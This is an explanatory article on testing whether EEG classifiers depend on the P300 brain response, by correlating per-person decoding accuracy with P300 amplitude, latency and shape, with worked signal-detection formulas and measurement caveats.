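# Testing whether a neural classifier relies on the P300 by correlating its accuracy with measures of the signal

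## What the test is and the background it needs

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage at electrodes on the scalp. Researchers train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to tell from a short stretch of EEG what kind of stimulus a person has just seen or heard. Some brain-computer interfaces let a paralysed person spell by flashing letters on a screen and using a classifier to pick out the flashes the person was waiting for. A classifier can do this accurately without anyone knowing which part of the recording it depends on. One common way to find out is to measure a brain response that neuroscientists already understand, most often the P300, in each person and correlate it across people with the classifier's accuracy for each person. The P300 is a positive swing in voltage that follows a rare stimulus the person is looking out for.

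Ehinger and Bonasch (2023), in *Decoding accuracies as well as ERP amplitudes do not show between-task correlations*, correlated a neural network's accuracy with the size of the P300 in 40 people. Participants watched a stream of letters in which one letter was the target, and the network learned to label each stretch of EEG as following a target or a non-target. They did the same for six other well-known brain responses in the same people. Accuracy for one person in one task ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 99%. For all seven responses, accuracy tended to be higher in people with a larger response, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.58 and an average of 0.42.

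Ehinger and Bonasch wanted to know why some people cannot operate a brain-computer interface, and they drew no conclusion about what the network had learned. But many researchers compute the correlation to argue that if people with a larger P300 are easier to classify, the network works by detecting the P300. Whether that follows depends on what an EEG recording contains, what kind of classifier is used, and what exactly "works by detecting" means.

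### EEG, averaging and the oddball task

An electrode on the scalp records the summed voltage of thousands of cortical neurons with millisecond resolution. Researchers note when each stimulus appears and cut out the recording around that moment, for example from 200 ms before the stimulus to 800 ms after. Each segment, called an epoch, contains the brain's response to the stimulus along with other electrical activity from the brain and body, which is usually larger than the response.

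The standard remedy is to average many epochs. Suppose every epoch contains the same response plus noise unrelated to the stimulus, with standard deviation σ. Averaging n epochs preserves the response but reduces the noise to σ/√n. For example, a response of 5 microvolts (µV) is hard to see in one epoch with 10 µV of noise, but averaging 100 epochs reduces the noise to 1 µV, and the response stands out. This averaged response is the event-related potential (ERP). Its components are its recurring peaks and troughs, each with a typical polarity, timing and scalp location.

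Classifiers often label epochs one at a time, without averaging, which makes them considerably less accurate. *Evaluation of convolutional neural networks using a large multi-subject P300 dataset* (Vařeka, 2020) compared a neural network with two simpler classifiers on recordings from 250 schoolchildren. All three labelled 62 to 64% of single epochs correctly. The same trained classifiers labelled 76 to 79% of averaged epochs correctly.

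The usual way to evoke a P300 is the oddball task. A person sees or hears frequent non-target stimuli with a rare target mixed in, and responds to the target by pressing a button or counting silently. The letter task above is an oddball task. It comes from *ERP CORE* (Kappenman, Farrens and colleagues, 2021), an open dataset of recordings from 40 young adults. The letters A to E appear in random order, each a fifth of the time. One letter is the target in each block of trials, and the same letter is a non-target in other blocks.

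### The P300 and its neighbours

After a target, the voltage over the parietal scalp, towards the back of the head, swings positive. Polich (2007), in *Updating P300*, defines the amplitude of the P300 as the difference between the average voltage before the stimulus and the largest positive peak within a time window, such as 250 to 500 ms. Its latency is the time from the stimulus to that peak. The window is a convention and varies between papers. *Decoding P300 as a shared neural mechanism for oddball target detection* places the component at roughly 300 to 600 ms. The P300 is larger when targets are rarer and smaller when the person is also doing a demanding second task. The most influential account is that the P300 occurs when a person updates their mental model of the situation because something relevant has changed, though Polich acknowledges that how and why the brain produces it is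 still unclear.

The P300 has two parts. The P3a comes slightly earlier and lies further forward on the head, and a rare distractor can evoke it even when the person doesn't have to respond. The P3b is the parietal part that appears after targets. Many authors write "P300" or "P3" when they mean the P3b, and papers on classifiers mostly do the same.

A negative trough, the N200 or N2, comes shortly before the P300. In *Target and Non-Target Processing during Oddball and Cyberball*, the N200 to oddball targets fell between 130 and 210 ms, the P3a between 240 and 300 ms and the P3b between 300 and 410 ms. Non-targets evoked a similar sequence, so a classifier has to distinguish targets by the size, timing or shape of these components rather than by their presence.

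The N200 complicates the correlation test because it occurs close to the P300 in time and often varies with it. Other components can complicate the test too. In *Brain-based control of car infotainment* (2020), people operated a car's information and entertainment system through EEG. In the main group, accuracy correlated at 0.58 with the height of the P300 peak but at 0.86 with the peak-to-peak amplitude, the distance between the response's low and high points. The difference suggests that the P300 peak was only part of what made a person's responses easy to classify.

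The test requires the P300 to vary from person to person. Kappenman and colleagues found that the size and timing of the ERP components they measured varied widely, even among healthy adults aged 18 to 30.

### What else an epoch contains

A classifier usually receives the whole epoch from all the electrodes, so it can also use signals that have little to do with the P300.

Any picture or letter evokes visual responses, which start well before the P300. They help a classifier only if targets and non-targets look different. ERP CORE largely prevents this by rotating which letter is the target, but other experiments lack this safeguard. *Decoding P300 Variability Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Solon, Lawhern and colleagues, 2019) drew on four earlier experiments. In one of them, the targets were people holding weapons and the background images were street scenes with nobody in them,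 so a network might separate the two partly by the visual response.

Movement is harder to avoid. Participants in the letter task pressed one button for targets and another for non-targets. Kappenman and colleagues accepted responses from 200 to 1000 ms after the stimulus, so the press and the brain activity that prepares it overlap in time with the P300. Ehinger and Bonasch give this overlap as a caveat to their accuracies. Silent counting removes the button press, and participants counted silently in some of the recordings that Solon and colleagues used.

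Blinks also contaminate the recording, typically producing more than 200 µV at the front of the head and 30 µV at the top, compared with a few microvolts for most components. The ERP CORE participants were free to blink as soon as they had responded, which was usually before the epoch ended. Zhang, Garrett and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of artifact correction and rejection in event-related potential research*, examined five components in these data and found that blinking differed between the experimental conditions for several of them. If people blink more, or sooner, after one class of stimulus, a classifier can use the blinks to identify the class. Zhang and Luck (2025), in *Assessing the impact of artifact correction and artifact rejection*, warn that it can then beat chance even if the brain signals for the two classes are identical.

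It is unclear how much this matters for the P300. Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2024), in *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, prepared the ERP CORE recordings in 2,592 ways and trained classifiers on each version. Removing eye and muscle artifacts lowered accuracy in most of the experiments. The clearest drops came in two tasks where one would expect them. In one, the classifier had to tell whether a visual target was on the left or the right, and people's eyes tend to drift towards the target. In the other, it had to tell which hand had pressed a button. The P300 task did not show as clear a drop, and the cleaning may have removed some brain signal along with the artifacts. Ehinger and Bonasch used the same recordings with a different network and noticed no effect of heavier cleaning on accuracy, though they mention this only in passing.

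### The classifiers

Two of the classifiers that recur in this work are linear. They compute a score

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where each x is the voltage at one electrode at one moment, each w is a learned weight and b is a constant. An epoch with a score above zero gets the label "target". The methods differ in how they choose the weights. Linear discriminant analysis pushes the average scores of the two classes apart as far as it can, relative to the spread within each class. Its stepwise form, SWLDA, also selects which voltages to include. It adds the most useful one, drops any that no longer help, and repeats until no candidate passes a statistical threshold or the list reaches a set length. The linear support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary so as to leave the widest possible margin between the two classes, with a penalty for training epochs that end up on the wrong side.

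The other two are convolutional networks, which learn their own filters from the recording. EEGNet is a small network whose first layer slides short filters along the time axis. With training, these filters pass some frequencies and suppress others. The next layer learns how to weight the electrodes for each filter. A third layer combines the results over time, and the last turns them into a probability for each class. Solon and colleagues trained a version with four time filters, each half a second long, and two electrode weightings per filter. Ehinger and Bonasch used DeepConvNet, which Schirrmeister and colleagues published in 2017. It stacks four convolutional layers and has many more parameters than EEGNet.

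In a linear classifier, one extra microvolt at a given electrode and moment always changes the score by the same amount, which is the weight at that point. In a neural network, the effect of that microvolt depends on the rest of the epoch, so how the network uses the voltage there cannot be read from a single weight.

Networks are not always more accurate, and much depends on whose data they are trained on. In same-person training, the researcher fits a separate classifier to some of each person's epochs and tests it on the rest. The classifier can use anything that separates that person's targets, such as an unusually late P300 or a habit of blinking after targets. Alternatively, the researcher fits a classifier to everyone except one person, tests it on that person, and repeats this for each person in turn. This classifier can benefit only from patterns that carry over between people, so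 it may do badly on someone with a large P300 at an odd time.

*Evaluating Deep Learning Performance for P300 Neural Signal Classification* (2023) compared SWLDA with several networks on data from 75 people. The networks did no better than SWLDA when trained and tested on the same person, but one of them, EEG-Inception, did significantly better when trained on other people. *A cross-subject decoding algorithm for patients with disorder of consciousness* also found that a network did better with training on other people. Across eight healthy people, EEGNet averaged 73% and an SVM 64%. Solon and colleagues trained EEGNet on three experiments and tested it on a fourth.

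The choice of training data changes what the correlation test compares. If the researcher trains a classifier on each person's own data, every point in the scatter plot comes from a different classifier, and these classifiers may have learned different things. Training on other people's data instead means that the points come from nearly the same classifier applied to different people.

### Four meanings of "the network uses the P300"

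The phrase can stand for any of these claims:

- The P300 carries class information. It differs between target and non-target epochs, so that something could tell the classes apart by it.
- The output varies with the P300. If the P300 in an epoch grew or shrank and everything else stayed the same, the network's score would change.
- Accuracy falls without the P300. Take it out of the epochs and the network makes more mistakes.
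- Nothing else contributes. With the P300 held fixed, changes in the N200, the visual response, the button press or the eyes would leave the score as it was.

A trained classifier relies on the P300, in the strict sense, if changing that component alone would change the classifier's output. Showing that the P300 carries class information does not establish this, because a network may not use all the information available to it. The presence of class information is a fact about the recording and doesn't depend on whether anyone has trained a network.

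A classifier can rely on the P300 and still lose no accuracy when the P300 is removed. Suppose it computes a score by adding the depth of the N200 to the height of the P300, both in microvolts, and calls an epoch a target if the score exceeds 4. Targets have 6 µV of each and non-targets have neither. Deleting the P300 halves the score for targets from 12 to 6, so the score depends on the P300, but 6 is still above 4 and no labels change. In noisy epochs some labels would change, and the number would depend on the N200 as well as the P300.

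It also matters whether the researcher retrains the classifier after removing the P300. A retrained classifier may make up for the loss by using the N200 or the button press. Its accuracy then reflects what information remains in the recording without the P300, rather than what the original classifier had learned to use.

The claim that nothing besides the P300 contributes is by far the strongest, and it is seldom the most likely, given what an epoch contains. Solon and colleagues lean towards it when they describe what their network learned as a general representation of the P300, reasonably unaffected by visual responses and eye movements. Training across experiments makes it harder for a network to exploit the quirks of any one experiment. But all four of their experiments involved button presses, so a network could also have learned to use the associated motor activity.

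A correlation across people supports some of these claims more than others. It most strongly supports the claim that the P300 carries class information, and gives some support to the claim that the classifier's output varies with the P300. It provides very little evidence about whether accuracy would fall without the P300 or whether anything else contributes.

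## Work out what the correlation should look like if the classifier uses the P300

Suppose a classifier separates targets from non-targets using only the P300. Researchers can then calculate how accurate it should be for each person from the size, timing and shape of that person's P300 and the noise in their single epochs. This gives them a pattern to look for before they compute any correlation. It also shows that the classifier's accuracy can correlate only moderately with P300 amplitude even when the classifier relies entirely on the P300.

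### One voltage per epoch

The simplest classifier uses one number from each epoch, such as the average voltage at a parietal electrode between 300 and 500 ms. Assume that this number follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with mean μ₁ for targets, mean μ₀ for non-targets and the same standard deviation σ for both. The separation between the classes, known as d′ ("d prime"), is

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

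The top of the fraction is the amplitude difference between targets and non-targets, and σ is the noise level.

The best threshold lies halfway between the two means, which is d′/2 standard deviations from each. A target gets the wrong label only if noise pushes it below the threshold. The probability of a correct label is therefore Φ(d′/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The same holds for non-targets, so

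balanced accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of targets and the percentage of non-targets that the classifier labels correctly.

If one person's responses to targets are 5 µV more positive than their responses to non-targets and the noise is 10 µV, d′ is 0.5 and accuracy is about 60%. Doubling the difference to 10 µV raises d′ to 1 and accuracy to 69%. But a second person with a 5 µV difference and 5 µV of noise also has a d′ of 1 and reaches 69%. Averaging n epochs multiplies d′ by √n, so averaging four epochs takes the first person from 60% to 69%.

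*P300 ERP System Utilizing Wireless Visual Stimulus Presentation Devices* describes a real system close to this simple case. Its classifiers used only the average voltage from 200 to 400 ms at two electrodes, one at the top of the head and one over parietal scalp. On single epochs, linear discriminant analysis reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.66, meaning that a random target epoch had a 66% chance of scoring higher than a random non-target epoch. In the Gaussian model, the AUC equals Φ(d′/√2), so 0.66 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.58 and a balanced accuracy of about 61%. The plain accuracy was 80%, presumably because targets were rare and a classifier can be right most of the time by labeling most epochs "non-target".

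### Many electrodes and time points

Most classifiers use hundreds of voltages from each epoch. The formula for d′ then becomes

d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Here δ lists the average target voltage minus the average non-target voltage at each electrode and time point. Σ is the noise covariance matrix, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The diagonal entries of Σ are the noise variances of each voltage, and the other entries measure how much the noise in each pair of voltages rises and falls together. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. *Introducing Block-Toeplitz Covariance Matrices to Remaster Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2022) explains that in this setting the class means are the average ERPs, and Σ describes background activity and other noise.

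The best linear classifier still has a balanced accuracy of Φ(d′/2) (Fang, Mei and colleagues, 2023, *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions*). If the noise is Gaussian with the same covariance in both classes, no nonlinear classifier can do better, so a neural network has an advantage only where real EEG departs from these assumptions.

If the noise in the different voltages is unrelated, d′² is the sum of the squared d′ values for each voltage. If the noise is correlated, even an electrode with no P300 can improve accuracy. Suppose one electrode has a 5 µV difference in 10 µV of noise, and a second has no P300 but 10 µV of noise that correlates at 0.8 with the noise at the first. A classifier can subtract 0.8 times the second voltage from the first, which leaves the 5 µV difference intact but cuts the noise to 6 µV and raises accuracy from 60% to 66%. Accuracy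 therefore depends on the noise that remains after the classifier has cancelled what it can, which may be much less than the raw noise at any one electrode.

### The prediction for amplitude

Suppose everyone's P300 has the same shape and timing and differs only in its amplitude, a. Then δ = a·u, where u is the common pattern scaled to a peak of 1, and

d′ = a·√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

The square root depends on the person's noise but not on the size of their P300. Accuracy should therefore rise with amplitude divided by noise, as it does with a single voltage. It rises almost linearly at first and then levels off, from 50% at a d′ of 0 to 69% at 1, 84% at 2, 93% at 3 and 98% at 4.

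Accuracy should follow amplitude alone only if noise is similar across people. Because d′ is the ratio of amplitude to noise, log d′ = log amplitude − log noise. If log amplitude and log noise vary independently with equal standard deviations, log amplitude correlates with log d′ at 1/√2, or 0.71. If the standard deviation of log noise is twice that of log amplitude, the correlation is 0.45.

The correlation can also fall if people with a large P300 tend to have noisy recordings. This is plausible, since a thick skull weakens both the P300 and background brain activity. If log amplitude and log noise have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between log amplitude and log d′ drops to 0.5. A classifier that used only the P300 would produce this correlation even if researchers measured amplitude and accuracy without error.

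Artzi and Shriki tested the role of noise directly in *An Analysis of the Accuracy of the P300 BCI* (2018). Nine people each spelled 50 characters with a flashing letter grid while the researchers recorded from eight electrodes. For each person, they estimated √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which they call the signal-to-noise ratio, and compared it with two measures of peak height and one of the area under the P300. The ratio predicted spelling accuracy best. This supports the formula, though the sample is small and the ratio uses the same quantities as the linear classifier whose accuracy it predicts. The result can't show that the P300 was the part of δ that mattered, because the ratio covers everything in the first 600 ms that differs between targets and non-targets, including any N200 or visual response.

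### The prediction for latency

A classifier trained on other people works like a template of their average response, which a new person's P300 may match poorly. Fang and colleagues also give the error rate of a linear classifier with any weights, and from it one can work out the cost of a mismatch. Let δ₀ be the difference between targets and non-targets in the training group, and let δ be the new person's difference. If the noise covariance is the same and the threshold is halfway between the person's two average scores,

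balanced accuracy = Φ(ρd′/2), with ρ = δ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹δ / √(δ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₀ · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The number ρ measures how closely the person's response matches the template. It is 1 if the two have the same shape and timing, whatever their sizes, and 0 if they have nothing in common. If the noise is white, meaning that it has the same variance in every voltage and is uncorrelated between voltages, ρ is the ordinary cosine similarity between the two waveforms.

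If the P300 is a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of s = 60 ms, shifted by τ ms relative to the template, the match in white noise is exp(−τ²/4s²). A shift of 60 ms gives exp(−0.25), or 0.78. A person who would reach 69% with a perfect match then reaches Φ(0.39), or about 65%.

| Shift from the template | Match ρ | Accuracy if a perfect match gives 69% | Accuracy if a perfect match gives 84% |
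|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 1.00 | 69% | 84% |
| 30 ms | 0.94 | 68% | 83% |
| 60 ms | 0.78 | 65% | 78% |
| 120 ms | 0.37 | 57% | 64% |

Real EEG noise is stronger at low frequencies, which makes timing matter more. In the extreme case where the noise drifts like a random walk, the best linear classifier in effect compares the slopes of the waveforms. The match at 60 ms then falls to 0.39 and accuracy to 58%. EEG noise usually falls between white noise and a random walk. A template averaged over people with different latencies is broader than any one person's P300, so differences in timing reduce its match slightly less.

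Accuracy should fall as a person's latency moves away from the training latency, by the same amount whether the response is early or late. A linear correlation between latency and accuracy can miss this pattern. Suppose the template peaks at 360 ms, and three otherwise identical people have latencies of 300, 360 and 420 ms and accuracies of 65%, 69% and 65%. The correlation between latency and accuracy is then exactly zero. If most of the people tested had later responses than the training group, the correlation would be negative, and if most had earlier responses, it would be positive. Researchers should therefore correlate accuracy with the absolute difference between each person's latency and the training latency.

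Solon and colleagues found evidence of this pattern in a neural network. They divided correct target trials into fast, medium and slow thirds by reaction time. The P300 came about 100 ms later in each successive third. The output of their network, which they had trained on other experiments, was highest for the medium third, even though the average P300 was about as large in the fast third. They warn that large shifts in latency can look like changes in amplitude in the network's output.

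#### Variation in timing within a person

The timing of a person's P300 also varies from trial to trial, which is called latency jitter. If the shifts are Gaussian with standard deviation j, the average match to a fixed template in white noise is 1/√(1 + j²/2s²). With 60 ms of jitter, this is 0.82, and accuracy falls from 69% to about 66%. Smaller amounts of jitter have little effect. *P300 ERP System Utilizing Wireless Visual Stimulus Presentation Devices* partly attributes its modest AUC to the roughly 31 ms of jitter added by its wireless display. By this calculation, the match would still be 0.94, and removing the jitter would raise the AUC by only about 0.01.

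Mowla, Gonzalez-Morales and colleagues (2020) found a much stronger relation in *A Comparison of Classification Techniques to Predict Brain-Computer Interfaces Accuracy*. They shifted each epoch in time, noted which shift gave the highest classifier score, and used the variance of these shifts to estimate jitter. This variance correlated with spelling accuracy at between −0.85 and −0.90 for three types of classifier. But the data came from only seven people, with several sentences from each. The estimate also rises whenever the P300 is hard to detect, because noise then determines which shift scores highest, so a small P300 with no jitter could still produce a high estimate.

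Convolutional networks might tolerate jitter better than a fixed template, and Solon and colleagues expected theirs to ignore small variations. Li, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the influence of latency variability on EEG classifiers*, found that EEGNet was still vulnerable to jitter. They trained it on recordings from 194 people to tell whether a face repeated the one before it, a task that doesn't centre on the P300. They isolated the part of the response tied to neither the stimulus nor the button press, and accuracy rose from 71% to 77% when they aligned its timing across trials. Some of that gain may be artificial, because they aligned each class separately, which required the correct labels.

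### The prediction for shape

The formula Φ(ρd′/2) applies to differences in shape as well as latency. Among people with the same d′, those whose response most resembles the training group's should be the easiest to classify. But modest differences in width have little effect. In white noise, a P300 50% wider than the template still has a match of 0.96.

Width also has its own effect on accuracy, because a wider P300 of the same height contributes more voltages that separate the classes. If the P300 of a person at 69% accuracy became twice as wide but stayed the same height, its match to the template would fall to 0.89, but d′ would rise by a factor of √2, and accuracy in white noise would rise to 74%. A tiny P300 can also have a perfect shape and still be nearly impossible to detect. Shape similarity should therefore predict accuracy clearly only among people with similar amplitude, width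 and noise, or when combined with those measures.

In *ERP-XTTN*, Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) used a classifier with separate parts for shape and amplitude. The first part compared the shape of each peak in an epoch with templates from the training group, ignoring amplitude. The second measured how strongly the epoch expressed each template. They tested the classifier on the ERP CORE letter task, each time on a person who was not in the training data. Shape alone gave an AUC of 0.644, amplitude alone 0.635, and both together 0.664, so either one evidently provides much of the class information. The templates covered up to four peaks in the response, so "shape" here includes more than the P300. EEGNet reached 0.723 on the same recordings, which suggests that it used information neither part captured.

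### How input scaling changes the predictions

Researchers usually rescale the EEG before training, and the method determines whether absolute amplitude can matter. *On The Effects Of Data Normalisation For Domain Adaptation On EEG Data* (2022) distinguishes between normalising everyone's data together and normalising each person's data separately. Wyman and Hirshfield scaled a new person's data with values from the training group, so someone with twice the voltage of another person still had twice the voltage after scaling.

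Solon and colleagues instead divided each person's recording by a single measure of how widely that person's voltages varied. Most of this variation is noise, so the division turns amplitude into roughly the ratio of amplitude to noise. A person with a 5 µV response in 5 µV of noise and a person with a 10 µV response in 10 µV of noise become indistinguishable. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) describes the general aim of normalising by person as replacing absolute values, which differ widely between people, with relative ones.

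Scaling each epoch to unit variance goes further, because the P300 itself contributes to the variance. With the 60 ms Gaussian component in a one-second epoch, a P300 with a peak of a µV adds about 0.084a² to the variance. In a single epoch with 10 µV of noise, a 10 µV peak becomes 0.96 after scaling and a 20 µV peak becomes 1.73, so doubling the P300 still nearly doubles the scaled peak. In an average of 100 epochs, with only 1 µV of noise left, a 5 µV peak becomes 2.8 and a 10 µV peak becomes 3.3, so doubling the P300 raises the scaled peak by only about 15%.

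Scaling an epoch shrinks the P300 and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If the classifier uses the P300, its accuracy should still rise with that ratio, and a weak correlation with amplitude in microvolts would not be evidence against reliance on the P300. Blinks complicate this because a large blink increases an epoch's variance, so scaling shrinks the P300 in that epoch more.

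Work by Li and colleagues suggests that a network can do without absolute amplitude. In their last step, they aligned latencies across people and divided the voltages at each moment by their spread across electrodes. EEGNet's accuracy did not change significantly. But because they made both changes at once, a gain from better alignment could have hidden a loss from removing absolute amplitude.

### How the training data change the predictions

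When the classifier is trained on enough data from the same person it is tested on, the match ρ approaches 1 and accuracy depends only on d′. An unusually late P300 should then not reduce accuracy, provided that it is equally late on every trial and falls within the epoch. Accuracy should correlate less, or not at all, with latency distance and with similarity to other people's responses, but it should still correlate with amplitude divided by noise.

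*Overcoming subject variability in P300 decoding based on quantification by deep learning* (Liu and Beyette, 2026) gives a rough measure of the mismatch. Liu and Beyette trained EEGNet on data from eight people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes progressive paralysis. The average AUC was 0.832 when the training data included other epochs from the person tested, and 0.781 when it left that person out. In the Gaussian model, d′ falls from 1.36 to 1.10, as expected if ρ were about 0.81. The amount of training data was similar in both cases, so the loss probably comes from differences between people. Those differences could be in the noise, the fit of the cap or other components as well as in the P300.

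Training on other people also fixes the threshold in advance. Suppose the training group has a 10 µV difference between targets and non-targets, with 10 µV of noise, so the threshold is 5 µV above the non-target mean. For a new person with a 20 µV difference and the same noise, accuracy is 81% instead of the 84% that a threshold of 10 µV would give. Accuracy can't exceed 85% however large the person's P300 is, because noise still pushes 31% of non-targets over the threshold. Wyman and Hirshfield saw signs of this problem in all five of their methods, where balanced accuracy was lower than the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

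Same-person training has the opposite weakness, a shortage of data. The letter task has about 200 epochs per person, about 40 of them targets. Suppose a classifier estimates the template from all of these epochs, using 100 voltages whose noise is unrelated. Errors in the template then reduce accuracy from 69% to about 60% for a person with a d′ of 1, and from 84% to about 77% for a person with a d′ of 2. The person with the weaker response loses more because noise makes up a larger share of their template. Under same-person training, a large P300 therefore helps the classifier both learn the template and recognise new epochs.

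## Measure the P300 in each person

To test these predictions, researchers have to reduce each person's P300 to a few numbers, usually taken from the person's averaged ERP. The same recording can give quite different values depending on the electrodes, the time window, the baseline and the epochs averaged.

### Choices to settle before measuring

Most researchers measure the P300 at Pz, an electrode on the midline over parietal scalp. Kappenman and colleagues used it for the letter task because the group's responses to targets and non-targets differed most there. Using one site assumes that the P300 is strongest in about the same place on every head. Averaging neighbouring electrodes makes the measure depend less on this assumption. *Childhood family socioeconomic status is linked to adult brain electrophysiology* averaged Pz with the electrodes on either side of it, citing evidence that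 such clusters give data at least as clean as a single electrode does. The exact choice of electrodes may not matter much, since *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* compared three sets for a different ERP component and found that the amplitudes correlated at 0.95 to 0.98.

The choice of reference also affects the P300's measured amplitude, because every EEG voltage is a difference between two places. Kappenman and colleagues subtracted the average of two electrodes near the bones behind the ears. Many researchers instead subtract the average of all electrodes. The P300 is positive over much of the scalp, so subtracting this average reduces its amplitude at Pz. Amplitudes measured with different references should not go into the same correlation.

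The time window works only if everyone's P300 falls inside it. Suppose a P300 is a Gaussian curve with a 10 µV peak and a standard deviation of 60 ms. If it peaks at 450 ms, its average voltage from 300 to 600 ms is 5.0 µV. If it peaks at 600 ms, half of it falls outside the window and the average is only 2.5 µV, so a late P300 looks like a small one. A wider window reduces this problem but includes more of the neighbouring components. Centring the window on each person's peak avoids the problem, but in people with a weak response, noise determines where the window goes.

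Researchers set the zero point by subtracting a baseline, the average voltage in a short period before the stimulus, typically 200 ms. This assumes that the brain is not still responding to something else, which fast displays make untrue. *Effect of Static Posture on Online Performance of P300-Based BCIs* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used a 200 ms baseline although a new flash began every 132 ms. A non-target three to five flashes after a target would have part of the target's P300 in its baseline, and subtracting that baseline would lower the whole non-target response.

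Slow drifts in voltage also affect the P300 more than earlier components, because the voltage has more time to drift between the baseline and the measurement window. A high-pass filter removes drift, but the P300 is itself a slow wave, so a filter with too high a cutoff distorts it. ERP Info's *Standardized Measurement Error now available in BrainVision Analyzer and MNE-Python*, a page of news on ERP methods, recommends a cutoff no higher than 0.2 Hz for the P3b. Heo and colleagues used 0.5 Hz, as did Wang, Healy and colleagues (2019) in *Use of Neural Signals to Evaluate the Quality of Generative Adversarial Network*. A higher cutoff may suit a classifier, which only has to tell the two classes apart, but still be a poor choice for measuring amplitude.

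Finally, researchers can measure the average response to targets or the difference between the responses to targets and non-targets. Zhang and Luck (2023), in *Variations in ERP data quality across paradigms, participants, and scoring procedures*, measured both responses in the letter task. The average voltage from 300 to 600 ms was 11.4 µV after targets and 4.3 µV after non-targets. More than a third of the target response also appeared after non-targets, and this shared part can't help a classifier tell the two apart. The difference removes the shared part and corresponds to μ₁ − μ₀ in the formula for d′. It still contains everything besides the P300 that differs between the classes, including the N200 and any difference in movement.

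The difference between the target and non-target averages is also noisier than the target average alone. With 10 µV of noise per epoch, 40 targets and 160 non-targets, the random error is 1.8 µV for the difference and 1.6 µV for the target average. People may also vary less in the difference than in the target response, so noise can make up a larger share of the variation between people.

#### Why the choices must come before the accuracies

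Each of these choices has several defensible options, so a researcher who has already seen the accuracies can keep trying combinations until the correlation looks convincing. ERP Info's *How to p-hack (and avoid p-hacking) in ERP Research* describes how easily researchers get significant effects when they choose windows and electrodes after looking at the data. If someone tries ten measures that are unrelated to each other and to accuracy, there is a 40% chance that at least one correlation will pass the usual 5% threshold. For ten versions of the same measure, the chance is lower because the versions are related, but it is still above 5%.

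One solution is to take the electrode and window from an earlier study. Another is the collapsed localizer, in which researchers average all participants and conditions together, choose the window from that waveform and apply it to everyone. *Adaptive Filtering with Fitted Noise Estimate (AFFiNE)* used this method to choose a window of 250 to 800 ms for the difference between targets and non-targets. *Dopaminergic and noradrenergic manipulation of anticipatory reward and probability event-related potentials* notes that windows from an earlier experiment may fit a new one poorly, while the collapsed localizer can miss effects that go in opposite directions in different conditions.

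Researchers should also avoid measuring each person at the electrode and time that best separate their responses to targets from their responses to non-targets. That procedure is a crude classifier, so the resulting measurement would correlate with the network's accuracy whether or not the separation came from the P300.

### Amplitude

**Peak amplitude**, the highest voltage in the window, is easy to understand, but noise inflates it because the highest point is usually one where the noise is positive. Suppose the true response is flat at 5 µV and the noise takes ten independent Gaussian values within the window, with a standard deviation of 10 µV in a single epoch. The largest of the ten values lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected peak is about 20 µV in a single epoch, 8.1 µV in an average of 25 epochs and 6.5 µV in an average of 100. Wang and colleagues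 defined single-trial P300 amplitude as the maximum between 400 and 600 ms, which is open to this inflation, though they also used a spatial filter to bring out the P300.

This bias can produce a P300 effect where none exists. If the responses to 40 targets and 160 non-targets are identical, the peak of the target average will still be about 1.2 µV higher in this example, because that average contains more noise. Subtracting the non-target average from the target average before looking for a peak removes this error, although noise still inflates the peak of the difference.

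Noise raises the measured peak amplitude in the same people whose accuracy it lowers. This bias can make a real relation between P300 size and accuracy look weaker than it is.

**Mean amplitude** is the average voltage across the window. It has the same value whether researchers measure it on the averaged waveform or average the measurements from each epoch. Using fewer epochs makes it less precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. LibreTexts' *Exercise- A First Pass at Scoring and Statistical Analysis* calls it the best way to quantify ERP amplitude in most cases. Its main weakness is that a late P300 or an overlapping component changes the average even if the P300 itself is no smaller.

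**Area amplitude** is the area under the waveform, in microvolts times milliseconds. If researchers count negative voltages as negative area, it equals the mean amplitude multiplied by the length of the window. Heo and colleagues counted only the positive area, from 300 to 550 ms. This prevents an overlapping negative component from cancelling part of the P300, but it biases the measure upward when the response is small. A person with no response and 2 µV of noise in the average would still have an area of about 200 µV·ms in that window, the same as a steady response of 0.8 µV.

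**Peak-to-peak amplitude** is the voltage difference between the waveform's highest and lowest points. It doesn't depend on the baseline, since shifting the whole waveform moves both points equally. But noise inflates it by raising the highest point and lowering the lowest, and the lowest point may belong to another component. *Subliminal Salience Search Illustrated* looked for both points between 300 and 1000 ms at Pz, so the lowest point could come after the P300. If the search starts at 100 ms, the lowest point may be the N200, and the measure then combines the N200 and the P300.

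**Root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude** is the square root of the average squared voltage. Over a whole epoch, it measures how far the voltage is from zero, whatever the cause. A P300 with a 10 µV peak and a standard deviation of 60 ms gives a one-second epoch an RMS of 3.3 µV. A negative wave of the same size gives the same value, because squaring removes the sign, and so does 3.3 µV of noise with no response. A correlation between accuracy and whole-epoch RMS is therefore weak evidence about the P300 in particular. A narrower window helps, but RMS still doesn't distinguish positive from negative voltages or a response from noise.

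### Latency

**Peak latency** is the time of the highest point in the window. Noise can shift it a lot when the waveform is flat. Luck, Stewart and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized measurement error*, examined one person's responses to 80 frequent and 20 rare stimuli. They estimated that if the recording were repeated, the peak latency would vary with a standard deviation of about 17 ms for the rare stimuli and 35 ms for the frequent ones. The latency was more stable for the rare stimuli, despite fewer epochs, because their waveform had a clear peak.

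A search window can also cut through a rising or falling wave, so that the highest voltage is at the window's edge and isn't a peak. Zhang and Luck guarded against this by requiring the peak to be higher than the average of the points around it.

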